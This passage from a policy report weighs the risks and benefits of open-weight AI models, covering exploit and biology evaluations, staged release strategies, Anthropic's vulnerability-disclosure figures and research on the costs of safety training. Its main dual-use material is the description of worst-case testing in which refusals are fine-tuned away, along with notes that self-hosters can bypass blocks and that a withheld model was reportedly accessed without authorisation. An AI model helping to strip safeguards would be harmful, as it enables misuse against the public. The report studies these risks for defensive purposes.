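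Newer open models may be better at building exploits. Kimi K3 failed to build a complete exploit in 41 attempts, but the American developer, which used different tests, says Zhipu's September model can build them. If the developer is right, open models gained this ability within about two months.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Measuring what a model adds in biology is harder because an attacker has to do physical work that no model can do for them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with that work. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that mimic the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic,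 Google and OpenAI, without the providers' safety classifiers. The rest had only the internet.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

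Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made success less likely. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish it.

The trial could have missed a large effect on the main outcome because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is evidence against a dramatic effect from those models, but it doesn't show that they had no effect.

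This may be partly because beginners can't tell when a model is wrong. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The health workers in Kano also had trouble picking out the good advice. A trained biologist could probably spot mistakes and ask better questions, so the results for beginners may not apply to experts.

The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. It ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for frontier models. They note that newer specialised models make fewer errors in biology, and that people are getting better at using AI. Anthropic's warning about Fable 5 and biological weapons came from its own tests, not from a trial with beginners in a laboratory. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker,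 because it supplied the laboratory and materials and never required participants to combine the tasks into one project.

The trial used closed models, but without classifiers these resemble downloaded ones. Of the models in the trial, GPT-5 scores highest on Epoch AI's index, at 150.0. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. If general ability is a fair guide to ability in biology, the trial shows roughly how much open models could help beginners in early 2026. Kimi K3 and its successors are stronger, and nobody has published a similar trial of them.

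Refusals offer little protection. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models used for comparison, and people who run the model themselves can get around those blocks.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before each release, a developer can't wait for a trial with human participants, but it can try to misuse the model. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned private copies to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and computer security. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

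OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the first of two questions the tests had to answer was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's High capability threshold. OpenAI concluded that even its own training methods could not do this. Overall, the copies it altered did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below the threshold.

The second question was whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and that the marginal risk over existing open models was minimal.

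OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rivals' models but fine-tuned only its own model for harm. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated how dangerous the rival models could become, which makes gpt-oss appear to add more danger than it did. Other weaknesses could make the added danger appear smaller than it is. OpenAI judged the safety of a model it wanted to publish, although an outside biosecurity group, SecureBio, took part in some of the tests. The results also depend on the fine-tuning methods of 2025, and attackers can apply later methods to the same weights.

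OpenAI had also tried to make gpt-oss safer by removing some dangerous biology from its training data. It expected this to lower the model's biology scores, but gpt-oss did about as well as a similar OpenAI model trained without the filtering. Bengio and colleagues cite more encouraging research, in which filtering resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. Filtering may work only when it is very thorough, so developers should test the model before assuming that filtering worked.

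Few developers test their open models this carefully. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the review's criteria for evaluating such models, and most met none. Many of the other 36 may be too weak to do much harm, but for most of them, outsiders have little basis for judging how much risk the release added.

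### Why reports of misuse are a poor guide

Records of actual misuse might seem more convincing than tests. Bengio and colleagues say that AI companies' analyses show criminals and government-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. Companies can often see such misuse of their hosted models because the requests pass through their computers. The abuse of Grok on X was visible because users posted the abusive images in public.

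There are fewer clear cases involving open models. One of the most serious is the 2026 attack on South Korean banks, reportedly carried out with a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An earlier example is Xanthorox AI, which was offered on criminal forums in early 2025. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) repeats a report that Xanthorox's makers built it for cyberattacks and designed it to run on private computers. He doesn't say whether they based it on an open model or whether anyone used it successfully.

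The small number of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. De Gregorio points out that when attackers run a model themselves, they can avoid logging its activity and switch off any watermark in its output. Investigators may find the stolen data and the malicious program without learning which model helped write it.

Suppose providers detect half of the serious misuse of hosted models, while investigators detect only 2% of the serious misuse of open ones. Then 100 reported cases with hosted models and 10 with open models would mean 200 and 500 actual cases. If investigators detected 20% instead, the 10 reports would mean only 50 actual cases. Nobody knows the real rates, so counting reports can't show which kind of model people misuse more.

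The lack of reports doesn't prove that there is much hidden misuse either. Attackers may prefer closed models because these are more capable and need no special hardware, or they may not need AI at all. Better evidence could come from sources that don't depend on a provider, such as seized computers, victims' records and criminals' discussions of their tools, though these would still miss the most careful attackers.

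### When small increases add up

OpenAI defended releasing gpt-oss partly by pointing to other open models that were about as capable. Later developers can defend their own releases by pointing to gpt-oss and the models that followed it, so the small additions to risk that Bengio and colleagues warn about can accumulate.

Suppose a developer may publish any model that adds less than 5% to the expected harm from everything already available. Ten models come out in turn, each adding 2%, and all of them pass. Together they raise the expected harm by about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). If evaluators had compared each model with the situation before the first release, the third would have failed, because the total increase would have reached about 6%.

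Comparing every model with a fixed starting point also has a drawback. By the time evaluators consider the third model, the first two are public and nobody can withdraw them. Blocking the third prevents only the 2% it would add, and people who would have used it for ordinary work lose its benefits. If another developer publishes a similar model, blocking the third may not prevent even that 2%. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from attackers elsewhere. A limit on the total therefore works only if it covers most of the developers who could exceed it.

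Defences can also lower the total. If companies fix their software and banks improve their security fast enough to cut the expected harm by 2% between releases, the expected harm after ten releases is about the same as at the start. The four to seven months that AISI measured are useful only if defenders make these improvements in that time.

Real increases are also unlikely to be an even 2% each. A series of open models may fail at the same step of an attack until one gets past it, as Kimi K3 did when it completed AISI's simulated attack. Its average progress rose by six steps out of 32, but for a criminal who needs the whole attack to work, the important change was from a model that usually stalled about a third of the way through to one that sometimes finished. Evaluators who look only at average scores could treat that release as another small increase.

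## Who is held back when a model is withheld

A developer that withholds a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers, so the effect on safety depends partly on which group finds a substitute first. A government hacking unit might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or wait for a foreign company to publish an equally good model, but a volunteer who maintains a small encryption library can usually only wait. Commey modelled this difference mathematically, and Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a real case to compare with that analysis.

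### Four policies and three groups

Commey imagines a developer that already has a dual-use model and must choose one of four policies:

- **Controlled access:** customers use the model only through a monitored or restricted service.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model immediately, and the developer publishes the weights on a set date.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with safeguards that users can remove.
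- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes them immediately with few safeguards.

Withholding or releasing a model affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute and strip the safeguards from published weights. Opportunistic attackers use whatever tools are cheap and easy to use, so there are more of them after a public release. Defenders, the many maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect software, cover more code when more of them have the model.

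While the developer restricts the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that a group's chance of getting one stays constant over time, at a yearly rate of *s* for the adversaries and *d* for the defenders. The average wait in years is one divided by the rate. If a group has several ways to get a substitute, their rates add. For example, a rate of 0.3 for theft and 0.5 for a rival's release gives a combined rate of 0.8, or an average wait of 15 months.

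With future years discounted at a rate *ρ*, the adversaries' expected years of access are

*s* / [*ρ*(*s* + *ρ*)],

and the defenders' are the same with *d* in place of *s*. The expression always increases with the rate, so restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when *s* is greater than *d*. In Commey's main example, *s* is 0.95, *d* is 0.70 and *ρ* is 0.35. Adversaries then get 2.1 discounted years and defenders 1.9, out of a possible 2.9. Commey chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

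### Why faster adversaries do not justify release

Publishing the weights gives everyone access at once, so a group gains only if it would otherwise still be waiting. The chance that a group would still be waiting after *t* years is e^(−*st*) for adversaries and e^(−*dt*) for defenders. In the main example, the chance after one year is 39% for adversaries and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release therefore adds more to defenders' abilities than to adversaries'.

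However, opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly all of it. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Commey gives a case in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps adversaries more because the model is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders.

Release also has benefits unrelated to security, such as privacy and lower prices, and a permanent downside, because nobody can recall the weights. The “faster” adversaries can obtain a substitute, the weaker the case always is for controlled access over publication. But if opportunistic misuse or the permanent downside is large enough, controlled access is still better no matter how fast they are. Publication is better even when adversaries have no substitute if its benefits unrelated to security are large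 enough.

Safeguards can be worthwhile even though experts can remove them. In the main example, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. Under those assumptions, safeguarded weights do much better than minimally restricted ones, but they could do worse if there were little misuse to deter.

### When a defender-first window works

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute for the model and before the developer publishes it. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which selected defenders put these protections in place, and *t* the length of the window in years.

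The probability density for a defender finishing at time *u* is *m*e^(−*mu*). The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−*su*). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives the chance of success:

∫₀ᵗ *m*e^(−*mu*) × e^(−*su*) d*u* = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

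In one of Commey's cases, defenders need two years on average (*m* = 0.5), adversaries need three months (*s* = 4) and the window lasts a year. The defenders' chance of success is 1/9 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 11%. The table adds two cases with faster defenders.

| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average time | Three-month window | One-year window | No end date |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 11% | 11% |
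| 5 months | 3 months | 31% | 38% | 38% |
| 5 months | 13 months | 42% | 70% | 72% |

Extending the window beyond a year adds almost nothing in any of these cases. When adversaries need only three months, faster repairs help much more than extra time.

The formula covers one typical defender and doesn't account for how many systems the selected defenders protect. It also assumes that their fixes work and that none of them leaks the model.

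### What the simulation shows

Commey compares all four policies by adding up the benefits and harms of each over time. In the main example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does slightly better than safeguarded open weights. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the simulation's two-year maximum.

Commey then varied 13 inputs, including the speed of adversaries, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. The simulation covered 2,048 combinations of these inputs, spread across chosen ranges, and found the best policy for each. The table compares these results with those from wider ranges.

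| Best policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of combinations, and would be probabilities only if every combination were equally likely. Nobody knows how likely any of them is. Narrowing the ranges, with nothing else changed, lowers the share of combinations in which controlled access is best from 32.3% to 7.7%.

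The direction of each effect is more informative. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 25.3% with the slowest adversaries to 12.9% with the fastest, and from 31.5% with the smallest benefits of openness to 6.5% with the largest. In this simulation, the best policy therefore depends at least as much on misuse and the general benefits of openness as on who finds a substitute first.

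### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). In June the company announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations.

In August Anthropic added the successor model, Mythos 5, to Claude Security, which scans customers' code. Customers see what the model finds but can't use it directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). This gives more defenders some of the benefit without giving a general hacking tool to an attacker who poses as a customer. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security.

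Propelex, a vendor, claimed that central banks, government agencies, healthcare systems and operators of critical infrastructure were outside the programme, though the June expansion may have changed that. It also claimed that a group of Discord users had gained unauthorised access to an early version of the model. If so, adversaries may sometimes be able to use a withheld model's capabilities without a rival's model or stolen weights.

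A hospital outside the programme still got Mozilla's fixes for Firefox, but nobody else was likely to check the code it had written itself or how it had set up its network. It had to rely on weaker models for that work. These were still useful. Anthropic reported in May that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

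In the first month, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see most of what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. As a result, nobody can calculate an overall repair rate.

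Public figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted totals in May, and the table compares them with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November. The totals cover several Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
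| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent maintainers about 150 reports a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 repairs, far fewer than the total of 629. KIberblick found that VulnCheck had counted only entries that Anthropic's public register marks as fixed, whereas the larger total includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report. The larger total is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck also sells data about software flaws, so it has a reason to criticise a competing source.

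Maintainers are slow to patch flaws partly because many are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they would have time to design patches. The companies that fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade anyone else to fix it.

Not every report describes a real flaw. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of Anthropic's findings, only about a sixth of the total, and judged 94.2% of those valid. By October the company had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

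Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that he had published by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor vulnerabilities and nine were still undecided. The 12% figure therefore probably understates the share of real flaws that maintainers have fixed. Maintainers also have to spend time rejecting false reports. Since 26 October, the curl project has required people to report minor and moderate flaws in public, because it could no longer handle so many confidential reports.

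### How soon others caught up

OpenAI announced a competing model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic launched its programme, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security in Public Beta* (2026). OpenAI also limited that model to selected defenders, so attackers did not immediately gain a substitute. If Zhipu's September model does match Mythos Preview at building exploits, anyone with enough hardware had a substitute after about five months.

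These dates allow a rough test of Commey's formula. An average wait of five months gives *s* = 2.4. Anthropic reported that serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, which gives *m* = 26. With no end date, defenders have a 92% chance of finishing first. But the two-week average appears to cover only patched flaws. Dividing the known patches since May by the average number of unpatched reports gives *m* ≈ 0.4, which lowers the chance to 14%.

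Neither result is a good estimate. The lower one counts false reports as unrepaired flaws and misses patches that Anthropic doesn't know about. Both count users as protected once a patch exists, although they still have to install it. Commey warns that the time between two releases isn't the time an attacker needs to obtain a substitute. Still, the large difference suggests that a window can work well for a company that repairs its own products quickly and fail for an overstretched volunteer project.

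An attacker can also find the same flaw without an equally capable model. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and another researcher later found it independently. They will therefore publish fixes more often instead of saving them for larger updates, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). VulnCheck reports that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in November. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the flaws before they were fixed, though some of the duplicates may have come from Anthropic's own scans.

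So far, we see little sign that attackers are using most of these flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that the total number of exploited flaws had not grown year over year in the first half of 2026, although people were cataloguing many more flaws. Defenders may have fixed the dangerous ones in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in. The half-year figures also predate Zhipu's September model.

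### Daybreak and the last step to users

The security researchers who complained about the limits on OpenAI's Daybreak programme were describing the imbalance in Commey's model, because attackers could already use open models instead.

In October, before giving GPT-6 Cyber to customers, OpenAI used it to scan the Linux kernel. The scan took ten days and produced 948 working exploits at a cost of about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 each. In those ten days, other contributors patched more than 100 flaws of the same kind and publicly discussed about 300 more, according to an earlier edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). This is some evidence that people can find such flaws without GPT-6 Cyber. Attackers could probably find some of them too, so withholding the model would not keep all 948 exploits out of their reach.

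After Linux's maintainers fix a flaw, the companies that distribute Linux still have to release the fix. Anthropic reported a kernel flaw that lets a remote attacker take control of some servers without logging in. The kernel's developers fixed it in mid-October by changing four lines of code. Two weeks later, the major distributors Ubuntu and Red Hat had not finished their updates. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature open to the internet, and saw signs that someone was already searching for vulnerable ones.

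A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* notes that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each. If only defenders have access to a model until maintainers publish their patches, attackers may therefore gain access just as they learn what to look for.

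Commey recommends tying the end of restricted access to results such as tested patches and protected systems. An outside body should verify those results, because a developer earns money from restricted access whether or not it helps defenders. But waiting for the slowest maintainer could keep other defenders from using the model long after attackers have a substitute. A sensible plan would also set a deadline for wider access, and bring it forward if someone publishes a comparable open model.

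## Where safety costs little or helps adoption

Withholding a cybersecurity model hurts defenders because they need the same capabilities that attackers want. But many other safety measures take away little that honest users want. Better filters, for example, have reduced both jailbreaks and false refusals. Some people therefore argue that the conflict between safety and benefit results mostly from poor engineering.

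### Why safety must cost something in theory

The argument for an unavoidable tradeoff is short. Let *A* be all the AI systems a developer could build, *S* the safe ones among them, and *U* a measure of how well a system does some job. Every system in *S* is also in *A*, so

max *U* over *S* ≤ max *U* over *A*.

The best safe system can't do the job better than the best system overall, and it can do the job equally well only if one of the best systems is safe.

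This reasoning is correct, but it doesn't show how large the loss is, and it compares two ideal systems that nobody has built. Suppose the best possible system would score 100, the best safe one would score 97, and a developer's current unsafe system scores 70. The developer could make the system safe and still raise its score to 80. The three lost points would matter only once the developer had nearly run out of other improvements.

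The size of the loss also depends on what *U* counts. In an invented example, a careless AI agent completes 95 of every 100 tasks, each worth $100 to the customer, but damages the customer's records twice, at $4,000 a time, so its work is worth $1,500 per 100 tasks. A careful agent completes only 90 but damages records once in 500 tasks, so its work is worth $8,200. The customer would choose the careful agent even without regulation.

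If the damage fell on strangers instead, the customer would choose the careless option at $9,000 over the careful one at $9,500. Safety therefore tends to sell when it protects the buyer, but a company gains very little from paying for a model that refuses to help someone else make a weapon.

### Measured safety taxes

A safety tax is the loss of usefulness, speed or money that a safety measure causes. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI measured one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). After they trained GPT-3 on people's judgments of its answers, it did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of the loss. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

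In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that small models did worse on many tests after this training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

Researchers still disagree about whether some loss of usefulness is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as an inevitable loss, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

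The largest published losses come from reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One set of examples had long reasoning before each refusal, and the other had a short, fixed thought. The table gives the model's average accuracy on three math and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to harmful questions.

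| Version of the model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but eliminated everything it had gained from learning to reason. However, the safety training was crude. It took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips and included no mathematics to maintain the model's skills. The measure of harm was also broad. Huang and colleagues count a question asking for the Spanish equivalent of the "f word" as harmful, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be false refusals.

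Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose ability in safety training because the examples come from other models or people and don't resemble the trained model's own writing. They had a smaller reasoning model rewrite each example in its own words before training on it. Training on the original short refusals cut its average accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten ones cut it only to 48.7%, and the model handled 96.3% of harmful requests safely, compared with 99.5% after training on the originals. On another set of safety examples, rewriting recovered only about three points of the lost accuracy.

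Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated the tax in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. At each step of training, they calculate the change to the weights that would most improve safety, *s*, and the one that would most improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that *s* · *r* is negative, they replace *s* with

*s*′ = *s* − (*s* · *r* / |*r*|²) *r*.

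The correction removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, if the direction that improves reasoning, *r*, is (1, 0) and the safety change, *s*, is (−1, 2), the corrected change is (0, 2). The guarantee that reasoning is unharmed is approximate because it assumes very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training examples.

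Sun and colleagues define the tax as any fall in reasoning performance from the model's starting point. This definition can miss losses because they train on reasoning problems at the same time as safety. Suppose the reasoning problems alone would have raised a model's score from 60 to 66, but safety training held it to 62. The tax would be zero by this definition, even though the model scored four points lower than it would have without safety training. Their calculation for a single training step avoids this problem by comparing the result with reasoning training alone.

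A similar problem affects the gain in general ability reported in *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which taught models about safety before the usual fine-tuning. Each model wrote out the goal of a request, the relevant facts and the possible consequences of answering, for both ordinary and dangerous tasks, and then trained on what it had written. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 25.4% to 4.9%, while the general score rose from 70.3 to 77.1. The ordinary tasks probably explain much of that rise. More usefully, the models kept most of their safety after later training on general tasks alone, which often weakens refusals.

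Together, these experiments suggest that safety measures probably don't have to reduce a model's general ability by much. They provide less evidence about the effects on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, since a model can do well in mathematics and still refuse a virologist's legitimate requests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training isn't enough to protect a model with published weights, even if it barely reduces performance, because anyone can train the refusals away. Developers can instead try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats. Bengio and colleagues found these tests encouraging.

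Their filter first checked every document against a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents passed immediately, and a small classifier could then review the rest. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for most of the training data they skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

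The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. They did much worse on questions about biological threats, and no better than chance in one format. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

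The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so computing costs would not stop a serious group, but having to find the right text might. The public collection the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and contains only relatively harmless material.

Removing more text from the training data also can't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When given a relevant passage, the filtered models could use it to answer. Another defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. This weakness matters less if an attacker who can find the passage could read it themselves, and more if the model can combine many passages in ways the attacker couldn't.

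The evidence also comes from weak models answering multiple-choice questions, which is very different from making a weapon. OpenAI's attempt to filter biology from gpt-oss's training data barely changed the model's scores. Casper and colleagues suggest that success depends on details of the filter that developers rarely publish.

More precise filters could reduce the loss of harmless material. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge such as biology. An unfiltered model could have matched their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on medical text with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was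 only one-thirtieth. The model trained with word and phrase filtering scored around chance on medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

That result also shows that filtering mainly hurts the users who need the removed subject. A model without medical knowledge may be excellent at law, but a hospital can't use it for diagnosis. If developers removed virology instead, most customers would never notice, but vaccine researchers would lose nearly everything they wanted from the model.

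Cybersecurity skills may be harder to remove by filtering training data. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general training, so deleting texts about hacking might not have prevented it. Deleting enough code to prevent it would ruin the model for programmers.

### A module that developers can remove

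With filtering, a developer that wants one model for the public and another for vaccine laboratories has to train each one separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the research company AE Studio and Anthropic, shows how to get both from a single training run.

They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the model learns from only some of them. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The output of a layer is

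core(*h*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*h*) + …,

where *h* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if the developer has removed it. Four modules give 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues scored each version by the share of its training that an ordinary model would need to predict text equally well. In a small test with children's stories, the version with modules scored 94% on general material, so using modules in effect wasted 6% of the training. Models with a separate filter for each topic scored 96%. With up to 20 topics, the score on general material was about 88%. In a more realistic test with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an unusual programming language, general performance was nearly the same as an ordinary model's.

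Modules worked better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model learns from them. A virology module that has already begun to specialise seems to absorb much of what the model learns from those papers. On the subjects the researchers wanted to remove, the modular model performed like an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while the filtered models performed like one that had completed 85%.

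The removed knowledge was about as hard to restore as with filtering, but the test was much easier to withstand than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because the attackers had about half a million tokens to train on instead of 300 million. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, and nobody has tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers also measured only how well the models predict text, which may not show what the models can help someone do.

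Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used its off-switch method in any Claude product and isn't sure it ever will. One obstacle is the engineering effort. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on adding documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training data, argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to implement and barely reduces general ability. Anthropic's modules may barely reduce general ability but still be hard to implement.

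If this approach worked at full scale, a developer could publish weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to approved laboratories as a hosted service. Most users would keep the privacy and independence of a downloaded model, but a virologist who needed both the module and a private copy could have only one of them. Anthropic's July statement on open weights mentions this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

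### What buyers say and what they do

Safety could also increase benefits by making people more willing to use AI. In a survey of 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, 53% of organisations named privacy and security as top challenges in adopting generative AI, according to Futurum Group's *Can Anthropic’s GRAM ‘Off Switch’ Make Dual-Use AI Safer Without Killing Utility?*. The survey doesn't show whether they would buy more AI if developers fixed these problems. Their worry is also mainly about their own data, and a model that protects that data can still help someone build a weapon.

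People often use products they say they distrust. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of people said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use had grown. Low trust may have kept some people away, but it didn't prevent rapid adoption.

Companies' purchases also support this. American businesses have adopted Chinese open models despite their weaker safeguards. Airbnb uses them but protects its own data, as the customer in the example of the two agents would.

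Insurance could make buyers care about harm to others, since an insurer that pays for the damage has a reason to charge careless customers more. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If exclusions spread, cautious companies may delay using AI until developers can show that it is safe enough to insure. That would give developers a commercial reason to make AI safer, but the requests alone don't show that any company has changed its plans.

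In the clearest observed case of weak safety hurting a developer, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over its sexualised images, and xAI lost access to those markets, at least for a time. A developer that expects governments to respond this way has a financial reason to protect people who aren't its customers.

### Postponed launches in Europe

Rules can also keep useful products from people, and technology companies often cite the European Union as proof. Several well-known AI products reached EU users late or became temporarily unavailable, but mainly because of privacy and competition laws.

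| Product | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Unavailable for about four weeks in April 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard | Arrived in July 2023, two months after its launch in most other countries | Data protection |
| Meta AI | Arrived in March 2025, 11 months after its first expansion outside the United States | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after its US launch | Competition |

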